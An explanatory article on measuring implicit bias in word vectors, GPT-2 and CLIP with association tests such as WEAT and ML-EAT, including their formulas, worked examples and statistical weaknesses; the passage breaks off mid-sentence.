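# Measuring implicit bias in GPT-2, CLIP and later models with association tests, and how prompt wording changes the results

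## Association tests in people and in models: the background

An association test measures how closely a person or a computer model links one pair of groups, such as the names of two ethnic groups, with a pair of ideas, such as "pleasant" and "unpleasant". Psychologists introduced the best-known test for people in 1998. Since 2017, researchers have run similar tests on AI models, which store words and images as lists of numbers, and have usually described the scores as measurements of implicit bias. Much of this work uses OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), which generates text, and CLIP (2021), which matches images with text. These models interest social scientists because they learned from text and pictures that people produced, so an association in the model might reveal something about those people.

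### The test in people

Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz (1998), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition*, introduced the Implicit Association Test (IAT) with a thought experiment. A person has to say "hello" to male faces and names and "goodbye" to female faces and names, as fast as possible. Alternating between faces and names is easy. If the rule is reversed for the names only, so that "hello" goes with male faces and female names, each half is still easy by itself, but alternating between them is hard, and the person has to slow down to avoid mistakes. The slowing comes from the person's existing associations between the faces and the names, so its size can measure how strong those associations are.

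The real test uses a computer and two keys, one for each hand. With flowers and insects it runs like this:

1. The participant sorts flower names (rose, tulip) to the left key and insect names (bee, wasp) to the right.
2. Pleasant words (happy, peace) go to the left key and unpleasant words (rotten, ugly) to the right.
3. The two tasks alternate. The left key now serves flowers and pleasant words, the right key insects and unpleasant words.
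4. The participant relearns the first task with the sides swapped, insects left and flowers right.
5. The tasks alternate again, and this time insects share a key with pleasant words.

The score is the difference between the average response times in steps 3 and 5. Thirty-two psychology students at the University of Washington took this version, some with the keys or the order of the steps reversed. On average, they were 167 milliseconds slower when insects shared a key with pleasant words than when flowers did. To compare results across tests, psychologists divide the average difference by the spread of the scores, which gives an effect size, d. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Greenwald and colleagues obtained 1.35 for flowers and insects, using the logarithms of the response times.

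Students were already known to like flowers better than wasps, so that preference was a good first check of the test. In the third experiment, which dealt with the more sensitive subject of race, 26 White students sorted first names typical of Black and of White Americans. They responded about 179 milliseconds faster when the White names shared a key with pleasant words. On a questionnaire that asked them to rate both groups on scales such as good–bad, 19 of the 26 had reported either no preference or a preference for Black people, but 18 of those 19 showed a preference for White names on the IAT.

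That gap is the reason for the word "implicit". The test turned up an association without asking for an opinion, in people whose stated opinions pointed elsewhere. Greenwald and colleagues raised a rival explanation themselves, which is that the students knew the White names better and that people tend to like what is familiar. (Psychologists still argue about what the human test measures.)

The first experiment also tested how far the result depended on the procedure by varying five features of it, including the number of words per category, the pause between trials and the key for pleasant words. Only the order of the pairings had much effect. Participants who met the easy pairing first showed an effect of 223 milliseconds, compared with 129 for those who met the hard pairing first. Both groups preferred flowers to insects and musical instruments to weapons, but anyone quoting the size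 of the preference would also have to give the order.

### What "implicit bias" means in a model

In psychology, an implicit attitude is a trace of past experience that people cannot correctly identify by introspection but that still affects what they feel, think or do. For a model, the term means only an association that a researcher finds without asking the model for an opinion. For example, a researcher can calculate whether the numbers a model uses to represent women's names are closer to those for "family" than to those for "career", whereas asking a chatbot whether women belong at home would be an explicit question. The calculation does not require the model to have an unconscious or attitudes of any kind.

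*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017), which adapted the human test to models, uses "bias" in a sense common in machine learning, to mean prior information of any sort. A link between flowers and pleasantness is therefore a bias, though a harmless one. The paper reserves "stereotyped" for biases that come from aspects of culture known to lead to harm, and "prejudiced" for actions based on those biases. An association test can detect a bias in the broad sense, but deciding whether it is stereotyped takes a judgement about the world, and whether prejudiced actions follow depends on how people use the model.

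### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding is a list of numbers (a vector) that a model uses to represent a word, a sentence or an image. Training gives similar vectors to things that are used in similar ways. GloVe, the older system that Caliskan and colleagues tested, gives each word 300 numbers, derived from counts of the words that appear within a ten-word window of it. "Wasp" and "hornet" appear near similar words in ordinary text, so their vectors are similar, even though GloVe has no other information about insects.

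To compare two vectors, researchers mostly use cosine similarity, which measures how nearly they point the same way. It runs from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (a right angle) to 1 (the same direction). The recipe is to multiply the matching numbers, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of the two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

This example uses invented vectors of two numbers each: rose = (4, 3), wasp = (3, 4), peace = (5, 0) and ugly = (0, 5). All four have length 5, so the cosine similarity of any two is the sum of their products divided by 5 × 5 = 25. Rose has a similarity of (4 × 5 + 3 × 0) / 25 = 0.8 with peace and 15 / 25 = 0.6 with ugly. Wasp has 0.6 with peace and 0.8 with ugly. Both are fairly similar to each of the other two words, but rose is more similar to the pleasant word by 0.2, and wasp to the unpleasant one by the same amount. Doubling rose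 to (8, 6) would change none of these results, because cosine similarity depends only on direction.

### How GPT-2 and CLIP learn

GPT-2 learns only by predicting the next word in its training text, without any separate labels. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every word that could follow. Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of 50,257. Training adjusts the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, to make the word that actually came next more probable.

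Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, collected GPT-2's training text from pages linked on Reddit in posts that had at least three points from users. They excluded links posted after December 2017 and removed Wikipedia pages, which left about 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes, after cleaning. GPT-2 therefore learned its associations with a group's name from pages that Reddit users found worth sharing up to that date, which are an unrepresentative sample of what people think.

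GPT-2 passes a vector for each token through a stack of layers, 12 in the smallest version and 48 in the largest, and researchers can apply an association test to those vectors. An important difference for testing is that GloVe has one vector for "bank" in every sentence, while GPT-2 computes one that depends on the words before it. GPT-2's vector for "bank" therefore differs between "river bank" and "savings bank".

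CLIP has two parts, one that turns an image into a vector and one that turns text into a vector of the same length. OpenAI trained it on 400 million images paired with text from the internet. *CLIP*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, describes the training task as predicting which of 32,768 randomly sampled text snippets was actually paired with a given image. Training moves each image's vector towards the vector of its own text and away from those of the other texts. After training, the cosine similarity between an image's vector and a sentence's vector indicates the model's estimate of how well the two match.

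This lets CLIP classify images into categories it wasn't trained to sort. To separate dog photos from cat photos, a user writes "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and CLIP assigns each photo to the text with the higher similarity.

### Zero-shot use and the text a researcher supplies

Zero-shot use means using a model as released, with no further training for the task. Radford and colleagues also tested GPT-2 this way on reading comprehension and translation, using the input text to specify the task. Association tests on both models are usually zero-shot because extra training would change the associations that the researcher wants to measure.

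Unlike an ordinary image classifier, whose categories are fixed in advance, a zero-shot classifier uses categories written by the user, so its results depend on what the user writes. In the same announcement, OpenAI described a test in which its researchers had CLIP classify photographs of faces using a list of labels that combined racial categories with a few egregious terms such as "criminal" and "animal". CLIP put about 32.3% of the people aged 20 or under into the egregious category. When the researchers added the label "child", the rate fell to about 8.7%.

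The model's weights were the same both times, but the longer list contained a label that lay closer to many of the pictures, and CLIP always picks the closest. Each percentage is a rate of offensive labelling for one list of labels, so neither is CLIP's real rate. OpenAI also reported that CLIP's classifications can be sensitive to phrasing, and that good performance sometimes takes trial and error with the wording. Like block order in the human experiment, the text supplied in an association test is part of the procedure and can change the score while the thing under test stays the same.

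### Why researchers still use these two models

GPT-2 and CLIP are far weaker than the best current text and image models, but their weights are public, so anyone can inspect the vectors behind their outputs. Many of the strongest models are available only as services that return finished answers, so outsiders cannot inspect their vectors. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that OpenAI at first withheld the full GPT-2 because of concerns about malicious use. By the end of that year, OpenAI had published the largest version with its code and weights.

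A researcher can download GPT-2 or CLIP, give it a word or, for CLIP, a picture of a face, read off the vector and repeat a colleague's test on the same model. Newer models with open weights allow this too, but GPT-2 and CLIP are small enough to run with little computing power and have years of published results to compare against. Findings about them show what this kind of training can produce, but the two models were trained in 2019 and 2021, so current systems need to be tested separately.

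### From response times to word vectors

Before GPT-2 and CLIP existed, Caliskan and colleagues adapted the association test from people to GloVe word vectors, calling their method the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). They kept the word lists from the human studies and replaced response time with cosine similarity. Students answer faster when flowers and pleasant words share a key, so the vectors for flower names should lie closer to those for pleasant words than the vectors for insect names do. To avoid influencing the result, they used vectors that GloVe's developers had already trained on 840 billion tokens of web text.

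They repeated eight human IATs in this way. In each row below, the first group is associated with the first attribute in both people and GloVe.

| Groups compared | Attributes | Effect size in people | Effect size in GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Musical instruments, weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| European American, African American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
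| Male, female names | Career, family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Mathematics, arts | Male, female terms | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Science, arts | Male, female terms | 1.47 | 1.24 |
| Mental, physical disease | Temporary, permanent | 1.01 | 1.38 |
| Young, old people's names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 |

The results agree in direction on every test, which is impressive for a system built only from word counts. But the tests were selected. Caliskan and colleagues chose tests of attitudes that are general in society and that had usable word lists. They also had to drop some African American names that were too rare in the web text, and they removed the same number of European American names at random to keep the lists equal.

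The effect sizes agree much less well. The association of male names with career and female names with family is the weakest of the eight in people and the strongest in GloVe. Caliskan and colleagues warn against treating the two columns as one scale, because the "subjects" in their test are words. For flowers and insects, the human figure reflects the variation among 32 students, while the GloVe figure reflects the variation among 50 flower and insect names.

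In a second analysis in the same paper, Caliskan and colleagues compared how strongly GloVe associates the names of 50 occupations with women to the percentage of women working in each occupation in the United States in 2015. The correlation was 0.90, so GloVe had learned something close to a labour statistic from the way people write. This complicates the word "bias" further, because an association of this kind can be both an accurate record of who does a job and a stereotype about who should do it.

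Caliskan and colleagues hoped that psychologists would use WEAT to test hypotheses on text before recruiting participants, and to study groups they can no longer recruit, such as historical populations. *ML-EAT* (2024), which revises the method, describes WEAT as one of the most widely adopted measures of bias in computational social science. Researchers in that field have compared gender biases across many languages, and the language of children's texts with that of adults.

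## How an association test is computed, and what its single score hides

WEAT starts from four lists of words. Two are the target groups, X and Y, which the researcher wants to compare, such as flower names and insect names. The other two are the attribute groups, A and B, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. Each word in a list is called a stimulus, a term from psychology. The test looks up the model's vector for every stimulus and summarizes the similarities between target and attribute vectors as an effect size, d, and a p-value.

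### From similarities to an effect size

Caliskan and colleagues begin with a single target word, w. They average its cosine similarity to the words in A, average its similarity to the words in B, and subtract:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

A positive score means that w is more similar to A than to B, and a negative score means the opposite. In the earlier example with invented vectors, rose had a similarity of .8 with peace and .6 with ugly, so its score is .2. The score for wasp is −.2.

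The effect size is the gap between the two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of all the scores together:

d = (mean of s(x, A, B) over X − mean of s(y, A, B) over Y) / standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over X and Y combined

Suppose that X has two words, with scores of .03 and .02, and Y has two words, with scores of .01 and .00. The group averages are .025 and .005, so the gap is .02. The standard deviation of the four scores is about .0129, which makes d about 1.55, a large effect by the usual convention. Three of the words lean towards A and the fourth leans neither way, but a reader who sees only the 1.55 could easily conclude that X goes with A and Y goes with B.

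(The .0129 is the sample standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared deviations by one less than the number of words. Dividing by the number of words itself gives a d of 1.79. The 2017 formula just has "std-dev". With 50 target words the choice changes d by only about 1%.)

Dividing every score by ten gives .003, .002, .001 and .000. The gap shrinks to .002 and the standard deviation to .00129, so d is still 1.55. The effect size depends only on the gap between the two groups relative to the spread of the words' scores, not on how large the similarities are.

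### The permutation test

The p-value comes from shuffling. If X and Y really did not differ in their relative similarity to A and B, it would make no difference which target words carried which label. The test first adds up the scores in each group and subtracts:

S = sum of s(x, A, B) over X − sum of s(y, A, B) over Y

It then pools the target words, deals them into two new groups of equal size in every possible way, and works out S for each deal. The p-value is the share of deals in which S comes out larger than it did for the real groups. (In their prose Caliskan and colleagues describe shuffling the attribute words, but their formula shuffles the targets, and *ML-EAT* follows the formula.)

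In the toy case, S is .05 − .01 = .04. There are six ways to split four words into two labelled pairs, and none of the others exceeds .04, so the formula returns a p-value of 0. This result isn't decisive, because a random split would produce the same arrangement one time in six. Longer lists make the test much more demanding. Eight words per group allow 12,870 splits, and 25 per group allow more than 100 trillion, so programs usually test a random sample of them.

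*Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) points out that a large effect size (d) and a small p-value don't have to go together. In the GloVe results, the test of male and female names against career and family words has the largest d, 1.81, with eight names in each group and a p-value of about one in a thousand. The largest race test, which has 32 names in each group, has a smaller d of 1.41 but a p-value of about one in a hundred million.

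### Why d stops at about 2

The formula divides by the standard deviation of the scores for all the words in X and Y, so a larger gap between the groups also increases the divisor. If the gap between the group averages is g and the groups are equal in size, each group's average lies g/2 from the overall average. If all the words in X had one identical score and all the words in Y had another, the standard deviation (dividing by the number of words) would therefore be g/2. Any scatter within the groups can only increase it, so d cannot exceed g divided by g/2, which is 2.

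The first draft of the WEAT paper, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), gives 2.0 as the maximum in a footnote. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) proves it. With the sample standard deviation, the maximum is slightly lower, at 1.73 for four words and 1.98 for fifty.

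This makes the usual labels "small", "medium" and "large" a poor fit at the top of the scale. Statisticians comparing two separate groups normally divide by the spread within the groups, which gives a number with no upper limit. A WEAT score of 0.8 corresponds to about 0.87 on that scale, 1.5 to about 2.3, and 1.8 to about 4.1, so an increase from 1.5 to 1.8 means the groups are much more cleanly separated.

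### The numerator as a product of two differences

A short piece of algebra shows what the top half of the formula measures. Cosine similarity ignores length, so nothing changes if we first scale every vector to length one. The cosine similarity of two such vectors is simply their dot product (multiply the matching numbers and add up). Write mean(A) for the average of the scaled vectors in A, and likewise for the other groups. Then:

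1. The average similarity of w to the words in A is w · mean(A), so s(w, A, B) = w · mean(A) − w · mean(B) = w · (mean(A) − mean(B)).
2. Averaging this over the words in X gives mean(X) · (mean(A) − mean(B)), and averaging over Y gives mean(Y) · (mean(A) − mean(B)).
3. Subtracting one from the other gives the numerator of d:

(mean(X) − mean(Y)) · (mean(A) − mean(B))

Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2018), in *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, write the test statistic in the same form. Scaled to length one, the invented vectors are (.8, .6) for rose, (.6, .8) for wasp, (1, 0) for peace and (0, 1) for ugly. Rose minus wasp is (.2, −.2), and peace minus ugly is (1, −1). Their dot product is .4, which equals rose's score minus wasp's, .2 − (−.2).

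The numerator thus depends on just two arrows, one from the average Y word to the average X word and one from the average B word to the average A word. It is positive when the arrows point in broadly the same direction. Turning one arrow relative to the other can change the numerator's size and even its sign. But if mean(X) and mean(Y) move by the same amount in the same direction, the arrow between them doesn't change, and neither does the numerator. So the test can't distinguish two groups that both lie near "pleasant" from two that both lie near "unpleasant".

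Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms, and any of them can make the result large. X may be close to A, Y close to B, X unusually far from B, or Y unusually far from A. Swinger and colleagues note that psychologists had already raised this point about the human test. Some psychologists responded with single-category tests, which assess one group at a time.

### ML-EAT: a separate score for each group

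The 2017 paper also had a single-category test, which scores only one word at a time. It divides the score s(w, A, B) by the standard deviation of w's similarities to all the attribute words. Caliskan and colleagues used it to compare its scores for occupations with employment figures. They also ran it on 50 names that both men and women use, such as Kelly and Jesse. The scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the percentage of people with each name who were women in the 1990 US census.

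*ML-EAT* (Multilevel Embedding Association Test), by Robert Wolfe, Alexis Hiniker and Bill Howe, extends this from single words to whole groups and reports results at three levels.

Level 1 is the ordinary d. Level 2 gives each target group its own effect size. For a group T, which can be X or Y, it first averages over the group's words to find how similar the group is to each attribute word, and then compares A with B:

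u(T, a) = mean of cos(t, a) over T

d(T) = (mean of u(T, a) over A − mean of u(T, b) over B) / standard deviation of u(T, x) over A and B combined

A positive result means that T is more closely associated with A than with B, and the calculation does not use the other target group. The test again computes the p-value by shuffling, this time moving attribute words between A and B. Level 3 reports the mean and standard deviation of the raw cosine similarities for each of the four pairings (X with A, X with B, Y with A, Y with B).

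In the toy case, the Level 2 numerator is .025 for X and .005 for Y. Both are positive, which shows the shared lean towards A that Level 1 hides. Subtracting one numerator from the other gives the .02 from Level 1. The effect sizes don't subtract this way, because Level 1 divides by the spread among the target words and Level 2 by the spread among the attribute words. A test can therefore have a large, significant Level 1 result even if neither group has a significant lean of its own.

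To sort the outcomes, Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe count a group as tied to an attribute if its Level 2 effect size is at least 0.2 in that direction and its p-value is below .05. Each group can be tied to A, to B or to neither, which makes nine combinations, or "EAT patterns":

| | Y tied to A | Y tied to neither | Y tied to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X tied to A** | A-Uniform | AX-Singular | AB-Divergent |
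| **X tied to neither** | AY-Singular | Non-Directional | BY-Singular |
| **X tied to B** | BA-Divergent | BX-Singular | B-Uniform |

Each pattern's name combines one of four directions with the letters of the groups involved. In a divergent pattern, target groups X and Y are associated with opposite attributes, and in a uniform pattern, both are associated with the same one. In a singular pattern, only one target group is associated with an attribute, and in a non-directional pattern, neither is.

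### The ten classic tests, taken apart

*ML-EAT* reruns the ten tests from 2017 on the same GloVe vectors, and its Level 1 results match the originals to within .01. Eight are the tests already compared with human results. The other two use names from a field experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), who sent nearly 5,000 résumés to employers and varied only the name. Candidates with European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview offer. An asterisk in the table marks a p-value below .05.

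| Targets (X, Y) | Attributes (A, B) | Level 1 | Level 2, X | Level 2, Y | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant (25 words each) | 1.50* | 0.60* | −0.69* | AB-Divergent |
| Instruments, weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant (25) | 1.53* | 1.15* | −0.59* | AB-Divergent |
| European, African American names (32 each) | Pleasant, unpleasant (25) | 1.40* | 0.46 | −0.31 | Non-Directional |
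| European, African American names (16, from the résumé study) | Pleasant, unpleasant (25) | 1.49* | 0.35 | −0.39 | Non-Directional |
| The same 16 names each | Pleasant, unpleasant (8) | 1.28* | 1.12* | 0.63 | AX-Singular |
| Male, female names | Career, family | 1.81* | 0.31 | −1.39* | BY-Singular |
| Mathematics, arts | Male, female terms | 1.05* | 0.38 | −0.33 | Non-Directional |
| Science, arts | Male, female terms | 1.23* | 0.83* | −0.05 | AX-Singular |
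| Mental, physical disease | Temporary, permanent | 1.38* | −0.65 | −1.20* | BY-Singular |
| Young, old people's names | Pleasant, unpleasant (8) | 1.21* | 1.09* | 0.94* | A-Uniform |

Every Level 1 score in the table is above 1 and significant, but the underlying patterns of association differ across the five tests. The clearest contrast is between the test of young and old people's names, which scores 1.21, and the test of instruments and weapons, which scores 1.53. Instruments lean towards pleasant words and weapons towards unpleasant ones, whereas young and old people's names both lean towards pleasant words, the young names a bit more strongly. The 1.21 therefore doesn't mean that GloVe associates old people's names with unpleasant words.

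People tend to imagine that each group in these tests is closer to a different set of words, but only the tests of flowers and insects and of instruments and weapons gave that pattern. None of the tests about social groups did. In the career and family test, nearly all of the effect comes from the women's names, which have an average similarity of .23 to family words and .09 to career words. The men's names are about equally close to both, at .16 and .18. This result supports the claim that GloVe associates women with family, but not that it associates men with careers.

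Mathematics words have a similarity of .10 to male terms and .09 to female terms, while arts words have similarities of .23 and .24. The significant Level 1 score of 1.05 therefore comes from differences of about .01 in each group, and arts words are more than twice as similar to male terms as mathematics words are. Weapons differ from instruments mainly in their higher similarity to unpleasant words (.16 against .05). They are also slightly more similar to pleasant words (.12 against .11).

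The average similarities to pleasant and unpleasant words are between −.01 and .02 for African American names and between .08 and .18 for European American names. *ML-EAT* suggests that African American names were too rare in the training text for GloVe to learn much about the words that go with them. So the three race tests detect an advantage for European American names over names that GloVe places near neither attribute, but none shows a significant link between African American names and unpleasantness.

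The lead could still do harm if a program ranked job applicants by how close their names are to pleasant words. It would put most of the European American names first, even though the other names aren't close to unpleasant words. For choosing between candidates, the relative score is the one that matters, and Level 1 is the right place to look for it.

The patterns have a weakness as well, because they depend on significance, and significance depends on the length of the lists. Flowers have a tie to pleasant words with an effect size of 0.60, based on 25 words per attribute. African American names in the test with the eight-word lists have a slightly larger effect size, 0.63, but get "neither". Mental disease, at −0.65 with seven words per attribute, also gets "neither". A group without a tie may be neutral, or the test may have had too few words to show its lean. (The same paper applies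 the three levels to historical word vectors, GPT-2 and CLIP.)

### Does dividing by the spread distort the result?

In *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) argue that WEAT systematically overestimates bias. Their simplest case has one word in each target group. With two scores, the standard deviation is always half the gap between them, so the effect size d must be 2 or −2, whatever the words. When they compared "dog" with "cat", using "womanly" and "manly" as the attributes, d was 2 even though the scores differed by only .001.

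They also showed how easily a researcher could choose the result by choosing the attribute words. "Door" came out as more male than "curtain" when the attributes were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they were "man" and "woman". Both results had an effect size of 2 and a p-value of 0.

An obvious objection is that the test shouldn't be run on single words. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues explain in their draft that they use "small baskets of terms" because most words have several meanings, which makes comparisons between pairs noisy. The p-values of 0 are also weaker evidence than they appear. Two words can be split between two groups in only two ways, so the formula can only return 0 or 0.5.

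But longer lists don't remove this problem, since dividing all the scores by ten leaves d unchanged however long the list is. Schröder and colleagues found an example in DistilBERT, a small language model, using job titles that people stereotype as male or female. They compared two selections of titles, and the smaller one separated the scores of male and female jobs more clearly but had a lower effect size. The effect size can therefore rank two biases in the wrong order.

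The score can also miss a bias. If X has scores of .03 and .01 and Y has the same two scores, the gap between their averages is zero and so is d, although all four words are closer to A than to B. If all four scores were identical, d would be undefined because the formula would divide zero by zero. A low effect size therefore does not guarantee low bias. *The SAME score* (2022), which proposes a different score based on cosine similarity, draws this conclusion from the same mathematics.

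Standardising is still useful because raw scores have different ranges in different models. By the identity above, a word's score can be no larger than the length of the arrow from mean(B) to mean(A), and that length varies between models. A raw difference of .02 could therefore be substantial in one model and trivial in another. Dividing by the spread puts every model on a scale from −2 to 2. *ML-EAT* defends Level 1 on other grounds, arguing that its sensitivity to small differences is a benefit and that its results often agree with human tests. A small gap that runs consistently through a list of names is worth detecting, but the size of d should not be read as the size of the bias.

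Schröder and colleagues similarly conclude that the test is useful for confirming that a bias exists but unsuitable for measuring its size. Confirming that a bias exists is closer to the test's original purpose. According to *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), WEAT began as an indicator to show that word vectors could reproduce the human results, and researchers only later used it to predict bias.

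### Problems with cosine similarity itself

Ethayarajh and colleagues also object that the score can depend on how common the attribute words are. Cosine similarity divides the dot product of two vectors by their lengths, and in GloVe and word2vec (a similar system from Google) more frequent words tend to have longer vectors. Suppose a target vector of length 5 has a dot product of 6 with each of two attribute vectors, so that the training text links the target equally to both words. If the common word's vector has length 4 and the rare word's has length 3, the cosine similarities are 6/20 = .30 and 6/15 = .40, and the target appears to lean towards the rare word.

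Gender tests mostly avoid this because "man" and "woman", or "boy" and "girl", occur about equally often. Pleasant and unpleasant words don't come in matched pairs. The race tests look particularly vulnerable, since European American names have a noticeable similarity to both word lists and African American names have almost none. If the pleasant words happened to have shorter vectors, European American names would appear to lean towards them, while African American names would show almost no such effect. The published similarities are as consistent with that explanation as with a real difference in the text, so a careful study would match the two lists for frequency.

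As a replacement, Ethayarajh and colleagues propose the relational inner product association, or RIPA. It takes pairs such as man and woman, finds the main direction in which the members of each pair differ, and calculates the dot product of a word's vector with that direction. It doesn't divide the result by the spread of the scores or the length of the word's vector. It has no p-value. In their view, whether an association is spurious depends on how often the words occur together in the training text, and word vectors don't preserve that information.

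Swinger and colleagues test whether names align with words more closely than they would if the word vectors pointed in random directions. They rotate all the word vectors at random while leaving the name vectors in place, repeat this 10,000 times, and compute a p-value from how often a rotation gives a match as strong as the original. The usual permutation test also gives a p-value, but it tests whether two groups of names differ from each other.

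Another difficulty is anisotropy, the crowding of a model's vectors into a narrow range of directions, which makes unrelated words look similar. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, corrected for it by whitening the vectors, which means subtracting the average vector from each and then rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction. They ran the ten tests on seven models before and after whitening. Of the 70 results, 12 lost their significance, eight of them in race tests, and 10 gained it.

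One of those losses was in GloVe, although Ono and colleagues used a smaller version than the 2017 paper did. The score on the race test with 32 names per group fell from 0.95 to 0.24, while the scores on the two tests with the résumé names fell but stayed significant. The career and family score barely changed, from 1.72 to 1.63.

Whitening is itself a choice, and it doesn't necessarily produce better scores. There is some evidence that it helps with GloVe, where the correlation between cosine similarity and human similarity ratings on a standard set of word pairs rose from .48 to .59. For word2vec, the same correlation fell slightly, from .69 to .66, so the case for preferring the whitened scores is weaker. This matters because a race test and both tests of gender with arts were no longer significant in word2vec after whitening.

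### The choice of words

The door and curtain example shows that someone who picks the words freely can get almost any result. Caliskan and colleagues had a reasonable defence because they took their word lists from earlier psychological studies, so they could not tune them to GloVe.

Borrowed lists also have problems. The science list includes "Einstein" and the arts list "Shakespeare", both men, though the test measures closeness to words such as "he" and "uncle". The list of unpleasant words contains "jail" and "poverty". A name could be close to these words because of news reports about prisons and incomes, even if no writer expressed dislike. All six words for mental disease describe how a person feels ("gloomy", "tearful"), whereas most of those for physical disease are nouns ("influenza", "virus"), and the "permanent" list includes "chronic", which often comes before the name of an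 illness. People sorting words with two keys may hardly notice these details, but GloVe builds its vectors from such patterns of usage.

The lists are also short. *ML-EAT* sets a minimum of eight stimuli per concept, but the disease test has only six words per target group and seven per attribute. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) criticises the field's small lists and adds that many studies have no control words. Without neutral words for comparison, it is hard to tell whether a similarity of .10 is unusual or typical of any two words.

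Repeating a test with different words can help answer these complaints. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) took much longer attribute lists from LIWC, a dictionary that sorts words into categories such as positive and negative emotion. European American names again scored as more pleasant than African American ones, so at least this relative difference doesn't depend on one psychologist's list of 25 words. The study found no clear difference in sentiment between men's and women's names.

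Two of the ten classic tests allow a similar check, because they use the same 16 names per group with different pleasant and unpleasant words. Switching from the 25-word lists to the eight-word lists changed d only from 1.49 to 1.28. The effect sizes for the separate groups changed much more. The one for European American names rose from 0.35 to 1.12, and the one for African American names changed sign, from −0.39 to 0.63. The new lists moved both groups towards "pleasant", and by the identity above, a shift that the two groups share cancels out of Level 1. So the comparison between the groups is fairly stable here, but the result for either group alone depends on which word lists are used.

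*The Proxy Presumption* (2026), a paper on turning embeddings into measures of social concepts, treats this kind of stability as a prerequisite. A researcher should then check that the score agrees with an independent measure of the same concept, and that topic or writing style doesn't explain the score.

A classic result can lose statistical significance when the same words are tested with different vectors. Caliskan and colleagues repeated all ten tests on word2vec vectors trained on about 100 billion words of Google News. Nine were still significant, though the effect size for the race test with the longest name lists dropped from 1.41 to 0.58. The effect size for the test of young and old people's names fell from 1.21 to −0.08, with a p-value of .57. They attributed this to the small number of names and how rarely the test's words appear in the news text.

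## Reading associations from GPT-2's vectors

GPT-2's vector for a word depends on the text before it, so a researcher can't look one up as in GloVe. The smallest version of GPT-2 starts with 768 numbers for each token and revises them in 12 layers, giving one occurrence of "wasp" 13 vectors. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) tested whether one fixed vector could stand in for a word's vectors across many sentences. In every layer of GPT-2, the fixed vector accounted on average for less than 5% of their variation, after a correction for what all words have in common.

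Anyone who runs an association test on GPT-2 therefore has to make three choices that the formula for d doesn't specify: which layer to use, how to handle words that GPT-2 splits into pieces, and what text, if any, to put before each stimulus.

### Checking the vectors against human ratings

One way to compare the options is to see which vectors best match human judgements of ordinary words. Psychologists have collected ratings of valence, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant a word feels, for thousands of English words. Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *VAST*, the Valence-Assessing Semantics Test, use the ratings like this:

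1. Take GPT-2's vector for every word on a rated list, all from the same layer.
2. Give each word a single-category score, with WEAT's pleasant and unpleasant words as the attributes.
3. Correlate the scores with the human ratings.

A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The list they use most has 399 words, which college students rated from 1 to 5. Most are very pleasant or very unpleasant, which makes the test easy. Older methods, which give each word a single vector, reach a correlation of .88 on checks like this. The check involves no social groups, so researchers can use it to see whether a set of vectors captures ordinary word meaning before testing it for bias.

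### Layer, word pieces and the start marker

With the template "This is ...", GPT-2's agreement with the ratings is .76 in layer 11 but only .32 in layer 12, the top one. The training task probably causes this drop, because by the top layer the vector at "wasp" has to help predict whatever follows it. Wolfe and Caliskan found that layer 8 best represents the word itself, because in higher layers the surrounding words have more influence on the vector. Even so, bias studies have often used the top layer, and *ML-EAT* does too.

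A separate problem is that GPT-2 breaks any word outside its vocabulary into pieces. Of 13,915 rated words, it kept 8,421 whole and split 5,494. A researcher can represent a split word by its first piece, its last piece, the average of the pieces, or the largest value in each position. The last piece worked best in *VAST*, which makes sense because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so only the last piece's vector can draw on all the others. But split words still did much worse than whole words, and the best layer differed between the two. Agreement for split words peaked at .46 in layer 8, while an equally large sample of whole words reached .70 in layer 0, before any processing.

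Split words are also rarer, and the experiment didn't control for frequency, so some of the gap may come from rarity alone. Either way, tests that use names have a problem. If one group's names are rarer in the training text, GPT-2 will probably split more of them, and the two groups' vectors will then differ in quality as well as in their associations. Wolfe and Caliskan avoided this problem for the attribute words by dropping the split ones, which left 23 pleasant and 23 unpleasant words in their comparison of split and whole words.

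Results also depend on the start marker, a special token that signals the beginning of a text. CLIP's text encoder adds one automatically, but people who use GPT-2 commonly leave it out. Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *Contrastive Visual Semantic Pretraining Magnifies the Semantics of Natural Language Representations*, gave GPT-2 single words on their own, first without markers and then with one at each end. (The end marker can't affect the word's vector, because in GPT-2 a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it.) With the markers, the best agreement with human valence ratings rose from .43 to .76, in layer 7 both times. On a set of 65 noun pairs that people had rated for similarity, the best correlation rose from .09 to .44. The .43 comes from the paper's results table, but its text gives .59 for the same score, so the size of the valence gain is less certain than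 its direction.

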